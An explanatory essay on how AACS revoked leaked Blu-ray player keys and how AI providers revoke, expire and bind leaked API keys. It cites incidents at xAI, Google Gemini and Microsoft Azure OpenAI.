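An expired key is a temporary problem as long as the manufacturer still issues updates, as Sony has done for the PS3 for ten years since discontinuing it. Under the agreement, a manufacturer "may" deliver a new set of keys to players whose shared keys have already expired, but doesn't have to. A manufacturer must also pay AACS LA an annual administration fee of at least $25,000, plus charges for keys, and AACS LA can stop supplying new keys if the manufacturer doesn't pay. Sony can easily afford this, but renewal may not be worth the money for a small company with a few thousand old players still in use.

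Sony hasn't supported all its early players for as long as it has the PS3. Its first stand-alone Blu-ray player, the BDP-S1, went on sale in North America in December 2006, within weeks of the PS3, and its last known update dates from April 2012. It may still play new films, because its keys have no scheduled expiry if they are unique to each unit.

*Determining compatibility between blu-ray player and discs* (gcbma, 2019) describes another old Sony player, which had the last software Sony released for it. It still played older discs, but many new ones failed, and slightly less recent ones worked only some of the time. The player's owner guessed that new discs no longer had entries for its keys. Other incompatibilities could have caused the failures, but this pattern would also appear if discs with old and new Media Key Blocks were on sale at the same time.

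Siliconera reports that the PlayStation 4 and 5 renew their keys automatically, while a PS3 owner has to install new system software. A console that has never been online can be updated from a USB drive, but its owner has to know to do this. PlayStation also warns that a modified console may be unable to install official updates, in which case its owner can't get a new key the normal way.

On PCs, several companies may have to cooperate. Sony's *The computer displays an AACS Key Has Expired error message* is a help page for Sony computers that came with InterVideo's playback program. Owners have to install all the program's available updates, from oldest to newest, and then obtain a new key over the internet. The Dell customer had first asked CyberLink, which made the customer's playback program, but CyberLink passed the question to Dell because Dell had customised that version.

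Key updates can't help a device that lacks the required hardware, even if the manufacturer issues them and the owner installs them. Ultra HD Blu-ray, the higher-resolution version of the format, went on sale in 2016. To play these discs on a PC, licensed programs such as CyberLink's PowerDVD required Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that keeps part of a program in memory that other software can't read. Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the eleventh generation of its Core chips. Someone who replaced an older PC with one that used these chips could no longer use such a program to play Ultra HD discs they already owned.

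## How well did revocation work when player keys leaked?

Scheduled expiry retires keys whether or not anyone has stolen them. AACS LA first had to deal with a leak in early 2007, less than a year after the first AACS-protected discs went on sale. Both Blu-ray and HD DVD, a rival format that lost out to Blu-ray the following year, used AACS at the time.

In December 2006 a rumour spread that someone had broken AACS. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AACS Cracked?* that the interesting part would be whether the scheme could recover with players already in people's homes. Keys to individual films soon leaked. In mid-February a hobbyist published a processing key that worked on every disc then on the market, and on 24 February a device key from WinDVD, InterVideo's playback program, became public.

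### The first test

| Date in 2007 | Event | Days since the WinDVD leak |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | A WinDVD device key becomes public | 0 |
| 6 April | AACS LA announces new keys for the affected programs | 41 |
| 17 May | A commercial copying program works on the new discs | 82 |
| 22 May | The first discs that exclude the old keys are due in shops | 87 |

The revocation worked. Princeton CITP reported that the leaked keys no longer opened the new discs, which some customers had received a few days early. But SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sells the copying program AnyDVD, had extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret. It waited until AACS LA had excluded all the leaked keys, then switched to its own. *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release* (2007), a message to a cryptography mailing list, relays a report that a test version of AnyDVD could copy preview discs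 of the *Matrix* trilogy. On 23 May, the day after the official release, someone also publicly posted a new processing key.

AACS LA's three months of work did not delay SlySoft's customers, who could copy the new discs before shops had them. People who relied on published keys waited one day.

AACS LA could examine SlySoft's program to find out which player SlySoft had used, and then exclude that player too. Princeton CITP expected this to take at least another 90 days, during which every disc on the shelves could still be copied.

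### Where the three months went

The licence required AACS LA to give player manufacturers 90 days' notice before excluding their keys, so that they had time to update their products. The WinDVD key was public for only 87 days before the new discs were due, so the notice period presumably began before then, when only film keys or the processing key had leaked.

CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) attributes much of the delay to programming. Issuing new keys is quick, but if InterVideo had changed only the keys, attackers could have repeated their earlier work to extract the new ones immediately. The company had to restructure the program so that attackers would need to start again, which takes months. A commenter disagreed, arguing that commercial tools make such restructuring easy and that the delay came from coordinating studios, software companies, AACS LA and disc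 factories. Both probably contributed, and neither suggests that AACS LA could have finished in a few days.

Abolishing the notice period would have been only a limited help, because factories still have to make new master discs, press copies and ship them. Princeton CITP put the shortest practical turnaround at several weeks. An attacker can start on the next player without waiting for this. The industry doesn't seem to have shortened the notice much since. Under the 2022 licence, honest owners of players with shared keys still get about three months.

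### What it cost honest users

AACS LA could have excluded the WinDVD keys immediately, but then people who had bought the program couldn't have used it to watch new discs. CITP called this too much collateral damage. Instead, users got time to install Corel's patch, which AACS LA described as "a straightforward online update", and manufacturers could check that users had installed it before the new discs went out.

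Most of the people who had to update had done nothing wrong. EFF, a US digital-rights group, quoted the *Los Angeles Times* reporter Jon Healey, who called revocation "a blunt instrument" because it affected every user of WinDVD and PowerDVD, whether they traded pirated films or only watched discs they had bought. EFF added that pirated copies carry no blacklist, which gives people one more reason to prefer them. Revocation also inconvenienced studios, which reportedly postponed some releases until the new software was ready.

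AACS LA also sent legal letters to websites to try to stop the published processing key from spreading. ITPro's *Blu-ray copy protection group criticised over hack* describes public criticism of AACS LA from the man who ran Blu-ray.com, a fan site. Users of the news site Digg kept posting the key until the site's managers gave up removing it. The letters could have done little to protect discs already on sale, because anyone who wanted the key needed to find only one copy.

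### A model of the contest

The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten predicted trouble before the WinDVD key leaked. In a post for Princeton CITP, he modelled the contest between AACS LA and its attackers as a game. The studios stand to gain the marginal value of protection, which is the revenue they would earn if AACS were unbreakable minus the revenue they would earn if it had no effect. Felten asked what share of that value they would keep.

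He made these assumptions:

- Studios release discs at a steady rate. The value of protecting a disc is highest on its release day and then declines exponentially. L is the disc's commercial life in days, defined so that about 63% of the value comes in the first L days.
- The attackers act together and compromise a new player every C days on average, with the same chance of success each day.
- With a compromised player, they can wipe out the remaining value of every disc already released, by publishing the films or the keys to them.
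- Once they do, AACS LA can identify the player and exclude it from all future discs.
- The attackers want only to reduce the studios' gains, and both sides play as well as possible.

Under these rules, the attackers do best to hold back a new key until enough discs have come out since the last revocation to make using it worthwhile. The studios keep roughly C/(C + L) of the value.

The formula is easier to derive if we assume that attackers use each key as soon as they get it. Each dollar of a disc's protection value is due an average of L days after release, and the next compromise comes an average of C days after release. The studio keeps the dollar if it arrives before the compromise. Dollars arrive at a rate of 1/L per day and compromises at a rate of 1/C, so the chance that the dollar arrives first is (1/L) ÷ (1/L + 1/C), which simplifies to C/(C + L).

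| Average time between compromises (C) | Share kept if L is 90 days | Share kept if L is 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 40% |
| 90 days | 50% | 81% |
| 365 days | 80% | 95% |

Felten had no good data on C or L. He guessed that C would be a matter of weeks and L a matter of months, which would put the studios near the 13% in the table. One reader thought L was much shorter, because no title in that week's top ten DVD sales had been on the chart for more than five weeks. The 21-day column reflects that suggestion. Another reader thought L should run until the film was shown on television, which would make the studios' position worse.

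In the model, AACS LA excludes a player as soon as the attackers use it, so the formula leaves out the revocation lag. Suppose that each published key opens new discs for another 90 days, and that the attackers start looking for the next key only after that. With C at 365 days, the studios are protected for 365 of every 455 days. Discs released in those 365 days keep 80% of their value on average, and discs released in the other 90 keep none. The studios' overall share falls from 80% to 64%. With C at 14 days, it falls from 13% to about 2%. SlySoft had its next key ready before the lag was over, which is worse for the studios than either case.

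### Objections to the model

Several readers thought Felten had left out something important. One pointed out that under the formula, the studios get nothing if C is zero. C had been zero for CSS since 1999, yet studios still put it on every DVD, so they evidently thought it was worth something. The reader's explanation was that most people won't go to the trouble of finding an illegal program, even if one exists. The same reader later suggested splitting the value into one part that even weak protection secures and another that depends on the protection staying unbroken. If weak protection secured 40% of the value, for example, the studios would keep 48% instead of 13% when C is 14 days and L is 90. This criticism seems right to me at the formula's lower end, though nobody has measured how much of the value weak protection secures.

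Mitch Golden, another reader, questioned whether the studios all want the same thing. Once AACS LA excludes a leaked key, the people who hold it have no reason to keep it secret, and publishing it lets anyone decrypt every older disc. A studio whose latest film nobody has copied yet would therefore prefer AACS LA to wait, while a studio about to release a blockbuster would want the key excluded immediately. AACS LA has to choose between them, and the model doesn't account for that choice.

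Michael Kleber observed that C and L aren't independent. If buyers learn that keys come out every few months, some will wait for them, which changes how a disc's sales are spread over time.

Ian G (2007) objected in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, a post to the cryptography mailing list, that revenue doesn't stop when someone announces a crack, and gave DVDs as the example. If cracks cost the studios little, AACS LA's failures mattered less than Felten's percentages suggest, but there was also less to gain from protecting the discs.

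The attackers' motives are the weakest part of the model. Felten told one reader that the best strategy rarely involves stockpiling keys, but SlySoft kept one in reserve. It sold a program to people who wanted to copy new discs straight away, so it had no interest in waiting for releases to accumulate. The mailing-list poster who wrote about the *Matrix* discs asked what happens to the model when C drops below zero. C is the time between one compromise and the next, so it can't be negative, but the time from a disc's release to the first copy had become negative.

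Later rounds of revocation had mixed results. According to dates hobbyists recorded on forums, SlySoft's program took five days to catch up with one new Media Key Block in April 2008 and less than a day with another that August. Public processing keys for two blocks from that autumn took about six months to appear. The first dates track updates to a commercial program and the second track the release of public keys, so SlySoft may well have been faster than the public with the autumn blocks too. For people without a commercial program, though, revocation was by then causing months of delay.

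### Finding out whose keys leaked

To revoke leaked keys, AACS LA must know which keys to exclude. Traitor tracing means examining a pirate copy or decoder to work out whose keys were used to make it. Jin and Lotspiech's *Unifying broadcast encryption and traitor tracing for content protection* distinguishes two situations: pirates either distribute a program or device that contains stolen keys, or stay anonymous and distribute only the films.

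A pirate program is the easier case, because AACS LA can test it. AACS LA makes a disc that only half of all possible players can open and sees whether the program opens it. It then divides the half that contains the stolen key in two and repeats the test until one key is left. With two billion positions in the tree, this takes at most 31 rounds. The method of Naor and colleagues can stop before identifying the player, once it finds a way to divide the players into groups that leaves the pirate program without a usable entry while honest players can still open the disc.

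A pirated film contains no keys to test, so AACS has a second mechanism, called sequence keys. *Renewable traitor tracing*, a patent application by Jin, Lotspiech and Nin (2007), describes a licensing agency giving each player a set of these keys, preferably at the factory. The disc carries several versions of certain moments in the film, and a player's sequence keys determine which versions it can decrypt. The versions differ only slightly, such as by a twinkle in a character's eye or a small change of camera angle, and a disc can have up to 30 such marks, according to December 2007 slides on the Chaos Computer Club's website. The marks survive conversion to another video format, so a copy posted online still shows which versions the player decrypted.

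Suppose a film has ten such moments, each in two versions, and AACS LA randomly assigns each player one version of each moment. One pirated film would narrow two billion possible players to about two million, a second film from the same player to about 2,000, and a third to about two. Tracing therefore takes several films, and the pirate can keep copying in the meantime.

By February 2007, Princeton CITP had not seen any disc that used sequence keys. All discs used the same 512 processing keys, and each player could calculate exactly one of them, so the leaked key narrowed the source to about 0.2% of possible players. AACS LA could more easily have used different sets of processing keys on different discs, so that a leaked key opened fewer films and each further leak narrowed the search. Princeton CITP couldn't explain why AACS LA hadn't done this. One reader suggested that the studios' production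 software wasn't ready, and another that tracing was pointless because everyone knew the keys came from two PC programs.

The second explanation points to a limit of tracing. If every copy of a program has the same keys, tracing can identify the program but not the person who extracted them. Even with unique keys, according to the Chaos Computer Club slides, AACS LA can find a person only if there is a record of who bought the player. People can also combine material from several players, though according to the slides the scheme should withstand this up to a certain number of participants.

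Pirates could evade tracing even more simply by holding keys in reserve. Tracing relies on what pirates release, so it could identify the key in SlySoft's current program but not keys the company hadn't used yet.

Once AACS LA traces and excludes a set of sequence keys, the next disc has to exclude that pirate and still make it possible to trace the next pirate. In *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, Jin and Lotspiech described a way to repeat this cycle. They also worked on a successor that would combine revocation and tracing, because schemes that did both tended to do only one well. Both were researchers at IBM, one of AACS LA's founders.

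### How far a few keys can go

Even perfect tracing and revocation may not be enough. *Pirate Evolution* (Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, 2007) describes a pirate who has several stolen key sets and uses as little of them as possible at a time. The pirate releases a decoder, waits for the licensing body to disable it, and then releases another from the same stock of keys. The paper calls each new decoder a generation.

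A scheme is immune if t stolen key sets can supply only t generations of pirate decoders. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu showed that the subset-difference method, which AACS uses, is not immune, because t sets can supply up to t log₂ N generations, where N is the number of positions in the tree. With 2³¹ positions, each stolen set can supply up to 31 generations.

At 90 days per round of revocation, AACS LA could disable ten generations in about two and a half years, but 310 would take 76 years. These are upper limits, and the actual number depends on where the stolen sets are in the tree. If the real trees are only 22 levels high, as outsiders have calculated, the same formula gives 22 generations per set and 220 for ten sets.

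Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu also designed a scheme that is immune to the pirate evolution attack, but it was not very efficient. They thought an operator might reasonably accept some risk in exchange for efficiency, as a bank tolerates some fraud. *Defending against the pirate evolution attack* (Jin, Lotspiech and Pehlivanoglu, 2010), which Pehlivanoglu later wrote with the two IBM researchers, addresses pirates who release keys very slowly to increase the number of rounds. The IBM researchers' approach reduces the number of generations but requires more data on each disc.

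### The PlayStation 3's signing key

AACS LA can exclude a leaked player key because other players don't depend on it. Sony couldn't do this when it lost control of a key that every PlayStation 3 relied on. Sony used that key to sign games and system software, not to protect films, and consoles checked the signature before running anything.

In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow presented flaws in the PlayStation 3's security at a conference in Berlin. George Hotz, an American hacker, published the console's master key soon afterwards. The BBC's *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key* explains that anyone with the key can sign any software, including unofficial games, and the console will treat it as Sony's own.

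Sony promised to "fix the issues through network updates" (Game Informer, 2011), but a member of fail0verflow told the BBC that the whole console was compromised and that only new hardware would solve the problem. GameSpot's *PS3 hackers make breakthroughs* also reported that a software update couldn't easily repair the damage. Sony could sign future games with a new key, but consoles still had to run the games people already owned, which were signed with the old one. Studios face the same difficulty with films on old discs.

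The signing key was therefore a root secret, at least for consoles already sold. In October 2012, hackers published another core PlayStation 3 key. Owano (2012) reports in *PlayStation 3 hack is decryption jolt for Sony* that games experts thought this left the system wide open.

Nate Lawson, a security consultant quoted in IBTimes' *PlayStation 3 Hacked*, thought the contest now favoured the attackers but that Sony still had "plenty of things" it could do. He expected Sony to rely on making its updates hard to analyse. Sony was still issuing updates in 2026, which partly supports his view, but they have never restored the protection the console had before 2010.

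The problem extends beyond one console. When fail0verflow obtained keys from the PlayStation 5, Schneier recalled his 1999 paper with Adam Shostack on smart cards in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021). The paper dealt with the difficulty of giving people a device containing secrets they aren't supposed to learn, and he thought its lessons applied just as well 22 years later.

### AACS 2 and the state of the scheme in 2026

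When the film industry prepared to sell films in Ultra HD, with up to four times as many pixels as Blu-ray, it insisted on much stronger protection. AACS LA launched AACS 2 in September 2015 after two years of work, according to its 2018 submission to the US Copyright Office. AACS 2 has its own licences, security rules and technical specifications, while the original scheme continues to protect ordinary Blu-ray discs.

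Older players can't play Ultra HD discs, and no update can change that. This was inconvenient for owners, but it meant AACS LA didn't have to accommodate any players or keys from the previous ten years. On PCs, where the 2007 leaks had come from, licensed playback now depended on Intel's SGX.

The new scheme held longer than the old one, but complete copies of Ultra HD discs appeared online in 2017, followed by dozens of disc keys. According to TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes*, by December a test version of AnyDVD could copy such discs using the leaked keys, while drive manufacturers were releasing fixes. The keys belonged to particular discs, so excluding players from future discs couldn't stop the keys from working.

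Honest PC users lost more, because Intel dropped SGX. CyberLink concluded that it could no longer feasibly support Ultra HD playback on newer systems, although Intel confirms that ordinary Blu-ray still works on them.

AACS LA has kept issuing new media key blocks for ordinary Blu-ray. Hobbyists had recorded version 78 by August 2022, although AACS LA skipped some numbers. The Blu-ray market is shrinking. TechSpot reports that Sony is leaving recordable Blu-ray, after Oppo, Samsung and LG stopped making players between 2018 and 2024. TechRadar's *If Blu-ray has a successor* reports that the industry thinks an 8K disc would be "a technical feat in search of a problem to solve". AACS 2 may therefore be the last scheme of its kind.

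Even people who own a Blu-ray disc still face a legal obstacle to getting around its encryption. *Crunchyroll a fait disparaître leurs copies numériques* (Legouge, November 2026) reported on a US petition by anime buyers for permission to recreate the digital copies that came with their Blu-rays. They lost those copies when the streaming service Funimation closed.

### Was the delay worth paying for?

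AACS never stopped determined people from copying films, but its defenders can argue that it only had to make them keep finding new keys. Once written, DeCSS could open DVDs indefinitely, whereas a program that copies Blu-ray discs needs new keys whenever AACS LA revokes the old ones. One of Princeton CITP's readers made the same point as a criticism, arguing that AACS could only prevent a copying program that never needed updating, which was futile if attackers kept up.

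How much revocation helps depends on how quickly a film earns its money. If earnings decline exponentially with time constant L, as Felten assumed, a disc that nobody can copy for its first two weeks keeps about 14% of its protection value when L is 90 days and 49% when L is 21 days. Even a short delay is therefore valuable if sales are concentrated in the first few weeks. But using Felten's longer estimate of L, CITP concluded that AACS LA would be almost as well off leaving the old keys in place if attackers need only a few weeks to extract each new set.

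These percentages don't show whether the protection paid for itself, because nobody has published an estimate of the total value they apply to. Felten thought that value could even be negative, since protection also deters paying customers. He and a colleague couldn't play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS's rules didn't allow their video cards.

The studios evidently thought the delay was worthwhile, because after years of leaks they asked for a stronger version of the same approach for Ultra HD discs rather than selling them without encryption. But manufacturers and owners bore part of the burden of that decision.

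## Can a leaked API key be revoked as a player's key is?

AACS LA can exclude a player only from discs that factories haven't pressed yet. An AI provider can cancel an API key within seconds, because every use of the key goes through the provider's servers. It takes longer to notice the leak and to replace the key without breaking whatever the customer built on it.

### One request to a hosted model

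Suppose a travel company uses a hosted model to answer questions on its website. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The company's program sends the question to the provider over an encrypted connection, together with the company's API key.
2. The provider's server looks up the key to see which customer it belongs to, whether it is still active and what it permits.
3. If the key is in order, the model runs on the provider's hardware, and the provider charges the company's account.
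4. The provider's server sends back the answer.

Anthropic's *Authentication* describes the key as a bearer token, which means the server accepts it from anyone who has it. To revoke the key, the provider changes one record, and the next request made with it fails at step 2. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then returns an "Unauthorized" error to the sender, according to its *mTLS Authentication*.

An AI provider keeps its own list of keys and checks it each time one is used, so it can cancel one customer's key without affecting any other customer. It doesn't need a tree of keys, which AACS LA uses only because players open discs without contacting anyone.

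The customer can still recreate the problem of shared keys. If the travel company uses the same key for its website, booking system and tests, cancelling that key stops all three. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends a separate key for each team member. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* recommends separate keys for development, testing and live use, so that a customer can disable one and keep the others running.

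### The satellite television comparison

Pay-TV companies had a similar advantage over disc makers. In a May 2007 message to the Cryptography Mailing List, Perry Metzger argued that schemes like AACS worked well for satellite television and that the film industry had applied them to discs without thinking enough about the differences.

Metzger wrote that when a satellite broadcaster invalidates a key, the only content it can make unusable is the signal on its way to subscribers. A film studio has discs in warehouses, and it has to send new masters to the factories. The broadcaster also stays in contact with its subscribers and can send them new hardware, while the maker of a disc player may never hear from the buyer again.

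Satellite pirates can't receive past broadcasts, so they need a key that works during the broadcast, and keys that leak slowly are of little use to them. For discs, Metzger thought that one newly leaked key every couple of months would effectively destroy the system, because a three-month-old film is still worth copying. He doubted that any redesign could fix this while the players stayed offline and in the attackers' hands.

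A hosted model is closer to satellite television than to a disc, and its provider has more control than a broadcaster. A broadcaster sends everyone the same signal and can't see who decrypts it, while an AI provider handles each request separately and can refuse any of them.

Someone who steals an API key can do more harm than a satellite pirate, though, in two ways. Every request made with the stolen key costs the customer money, whereas a pirate viewer adds nothing to anyone's bill. Even brief access can also be enough to do harm, because the thief keeps any answers the model has already given.

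### How many keys leak

Programmers often leave keys in their code by mistake. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public code in 2025, including passwords and keys of all kinds. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, about 4.5% of the total and 81% more than in 2024.

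Besides access to models, the AI figure covers tools that link several models together and search services that supply models with information. Leaks from these tools and services grew about five times as fast as leaks from the main model providers.

GitGuardian's count can include keys that don't work, because its software looks for strings in the format that a particular service uses. If the format is distinctive, the software counts the key without trying it. If the format often produces false alarms, the software counts the key only if its first appearance is valid. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so part of the 81% increase may come from better detection. It reprocessed data back to 2021 with an improved filter for false alarms, which makes the years easier to compare but may not remove this effect.

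GitGuardian's evidence on how long secrets keep working is worse for customers. When it retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. The sample covers every kind of credential and predates most of the growth in AI services. GitGuardian gives no equivalent figure for AI keys, but a smaller share of them may well keep working, because some AI providers now cancel exposed keys automatically.

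In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian found them. Many were for databases or search services. The 8.8% isn't comparable to the 64%, which is a share of credentials already known to work.

Replacing a leaked key can break a working program if the customer misses a copy, which is an understandable reason to leave the key alone. After an attack on software developers' machines in 2025, GitGuardian analysed the stolen data and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

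Warning the owner of a leaked credential often achieves little, but the issuer can make it stop working without finding every copy. In a joint project with Google, GitGuardian looked for leaked private keys behind website certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied. The keys and certificates went out of use only after the researchers approached the authorities that had issued the certificates.

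### When the code host tells the provider

GitHub has sent leaked credentials to their issuers since 2018, and it extended this to OpenAI's keys in June 2021. GitHub (2021) says it scans each change to public code and forwards any key it finds to the issuer, which automatically disables the key and notifies the owner. The process takes a few seconds.

Anthropic joined in August 2024. GitHub (2024) announced that it would forward exposed keys to Anthropic, which would revoke them. Anthropic says it deactivates these keys automatically and emails the affected user.

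Not every alert leads to a cancelled key. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* separates partner alerts, which go to the issuer, from user alerts, which go to the owner of the code. GitHub also offers push protection, which tries to stop a key from reaching the site. It covers Anthropic's ordinary API keys in all three ways, but for some other services it alerts only the owner, who then has to cancel the key.

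New AI companies can go months without this protection. GitHub's *Secret protection expands default pattern support* (October 2025) lists key formats for DeepSeek, Mistral, Cohere and Google's Gemini among the additions of the previous two months. DeepSeek had become popular at the start of 2025, and GitGuardian found 113,000 of its keys in public code that year. At first, GitHub seems to have used the new formats only to alert the owner.

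Scanning misses keys that leak outside public code. GitHub scans public repositories (collections of code) for free, but most owners of private ones have to pay. GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of incidents began entirely outside code, in places such as chat and project-management tools. An intruder who gets into a company's internal systems can pick up keys that no public scanner has detected.

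A thief who never publishes a stolen key is harder still to detect. SlySoft had the same advantage in 2007, when it held a player key in reserve. The AI provider doesn't need traitor tracing to find out whose key it is, because the key identifies the customer on every request. But the customer and the thief send the same key, so the provider has to identify the thief's requests, usually from a change in how much the account is used, for what, or from where.

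### Three cases from 2024 to 2026

On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian alerted an xAI employee that their code on GitHub exposed an API key. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). The models included unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and others apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

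The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team asked GitGuardian to submit the problem through xAI's programme for outside security researchers. A few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity doesn't report when xAI revoked the key, and deleting the code would not have stopped anyone who had already copied it from using the key.

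Another key leaked that July, when an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency published one that gave access to more than four dozen xAI models (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* dates the leak to 13 July. The employee reportedly removed the key from the code soon after GitGuardian's email, but researchers found that it still worked the next day. Neither outlet reported that anyone had misused the key.

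In Google's case, developers had long put API keys on public web pages for services such as Google Maps, where the keys only identified the project and weren't supposed to be secret. Some of those keys later gained access to Gemini without their owners realising. Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (2026) describes what happened after the security company reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Google first replied that this was intended behaviour, then changed its mind and asked for the list of 2,863 exposed keys. By 12 December, 21 days after the report, it had begun blocking exposed keys from accessing Gemini.

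Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays customers' own accounts of large bills: $82,000 in 48 hours for a developer posting on Reddit, $10,000 for a small business owner, and $1 million for one developer. At the rate in the first account, each hour of delay would cost about $1,700, so even a delay that would be very short for Blu-ray revocation can be expensive.

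Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that a group was abusing Azure OpenAI, its service that rents out OpenAI's models, and revoked the group's access, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. The group used credentials belonging to Microsoft's customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, altered the service and resold access to people who used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things.

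Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reported that the company was also preparing to refer people to the police.

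On the day it announced the new court filing, Microsoft said the seizure had disrupted the group's ability to run its services and led some members to blame one another. This is Microsoft's own assessment from that day, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

The lawsuit suggests why cancelling keys may not be enough against resellers. A reseller can pass its buyers' requests through its own system, so the buyers don't need to hold a stolen key. If the provider cancels one key, the reseller can switch to another, and its buyers may not notice. Seizing the website took away a part of the business that was harder to replace than a key.

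### Replacing a key without an outage

A company whose key has leaked wants to shut out the thief and keep its own service running, but the thief and the service use the same key. If Anthropic deactivates the travel company's key as soon as GitHub finds it, the company's website stops answering questions until someone installs a new key.

Google advises customers who suspect a leak to create a new key, update their program, confirm that it works, and only then disable the old key. This avoids an outage, but a thief can keep using the leaked key in the meantime. Google also offers a newer type of key that it can disable quickly when its systems detect a leak.

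AACS LA faced the same choice over WinDVD and gave honest users three months. An API customer needs much less time, because it can change a setting on its own servers without waiting for a factory to press discs. How long the change takes depends mostly on whether the customer knows where all its copies of the key are.

Google also required customers to replace keys that had never leaked. After the problem with the Maps keys, it set September 2026 as the date from which Gemini would refuse all keys of the old type. Customers who hadn't switched by then would lose all service at once. PlayStation 3 owners face a similar problem when their Blu-ray key expires, but their consoles can still play old discs.

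### Keys with a time limit

A customer can limit the harm from a leak it never discovers by giving each key an expiry date. OpenAI's customers can do this when they create a key, and their administrators can set a maximum lifetime for all the company's keys. Anthropic suggests replacing keys regularly, for example every 90 days. Under a 30-day limit, the key that the xAI employee leaked would have stopped working by 1 April 2025, even if nobody had read GitGuardian's email.

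If a thief copies a key at a random point in its lifetime, the copy will work for half that lifetime on average, or 45 days for a 90-day key. AACS LA's shared key sets last at least 17 months, so a secretly copied set would open new discs for an average of at least eight and a half months.

Short-lived tokens reduce this much further. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes how a customer's program can work without storing an OpenAI key. The program sends OpenAI proof of an identity issued by a system the customer already uses, such as its cloud provider, and gets a temporary token in exchange. In one version, which uses certificates, the token lasts an hour at most, so a stolen one would work for half an hour on average.

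Anthropic offers a similar system in which each program can have its own identity, permissions and activity log instead of a shared key, according to *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. This helps with detection as well as expiry, since unusual requests are easier to spot in one program's log than in a whole company's.

Frequent renewal is practical only because software does it. AACS LA couldn't have asked people to update their players every hour, but OpenAI's code libraries fetch new tokens automatically. However, the customer has to set up the identity system, and the customer's programs stop working if that system is down for longer than a token lasts. Short-lived tokens don't help if an intruder controls the customer's machine, because the intruder can request new tokens just as the real program does.

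### Tying a token to one machine

A bearer token works from any computer. Two internet standards describe tokens that work only for a machine holding a particular private key, which never leaves that machine.

- **RFC 8705** (2020) uses certificates. When the machine connects, it presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a fingerprint of that certificate, and the server rejects the token if the fingerprint and the certificate don't match.
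- **RFC 9449** (2023) uses a signature on each request. The machine signs a short statement giving the address it is contacting and the time, and the token contains a fingerprint of the key that can verify the signature. Someone who copies only the token can't produce new signatures.

This resembles how a PC's disc drive and playback program check each other's certificates under AACS, but the AI provider takes part in every exchange.

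OpenAI gives companies part of this protection. Under OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, a company can require each request to carry an accepted certificate as well as a key or token, so a thief who has only the key can't use it. But according to OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates*, the token isn't bound to the certificate. A token stolen from one of the company's machines would therefore work from another machine with its own accepted certificate. xAI offers enterprise customers a comparable check, which applies to a whole team, not to individual keys.

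Certificates also need to be revoked if they are stolen, but OpenAI doesn't check the standard lists of revoked certificates. If someone steals a certificate and its private key, the customer has to change its own settings. The customer can deactivate the root certificate, which vouches for all the certificates below it, but then every machine relying on that root loses access. OpenAI also lets customers narrow the rules for which certificates are accepted under a root, which may avoid this problem. AACS is better equipped in this one respect because its revocation lists identify individual drives and programs.

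Binding a key to a machine should still work better here than it did for Blu-ray players. A player's owner may want to extract its keys, but the travel company pays for whatever a thief does with its key, so it has good reason to store the private key securely, perhaps in a chip that won't release it.

Phone apps are an exception, because they run on devices that belong to the app's users. OpenAI tells customers never to put an API key in a phone app or web page, where users could take it, and to route requests through their own servers. Anthropic also offers App Attest for apps on Apple devices. An app gets a short-lived token only if the device can show that it is running a genuine copy. Of the methods AI providers offer, this is the most like a Blu-ray player's keys, because it has to work on a machine whose owner may be the attacker.

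Customers can also restrict keys by internet address or by cost. OpenAI can reject every request from an address that isn't on the customer's list, even if the key is valid. It can also enforce a hard monthly spending limit, which stops requests, unlike a spending alert. OpenAI warns that the limit can block legitimate requests too, and that spending may slightly exceed it because enforcement isn't instantaneous. If a thief uses up the month's budget, the limit reduces the customer's bill but may also cut off their service.

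| Measure | What it stops | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Key that expires after 90 days | An undetected thief, within 90 days | Any program the customer forgets to update |
| Token that lasts an hour | Use of a copied token after an hour | All the customer's programs, if the identity system fails |
| Certificate required with each request | Use of a stolen key alone | Programs whose certificate is missing or out of date |
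| Token bound to a machine's private key | Use of a copied token on any other machine | Programs that move between machines without getting a new token |
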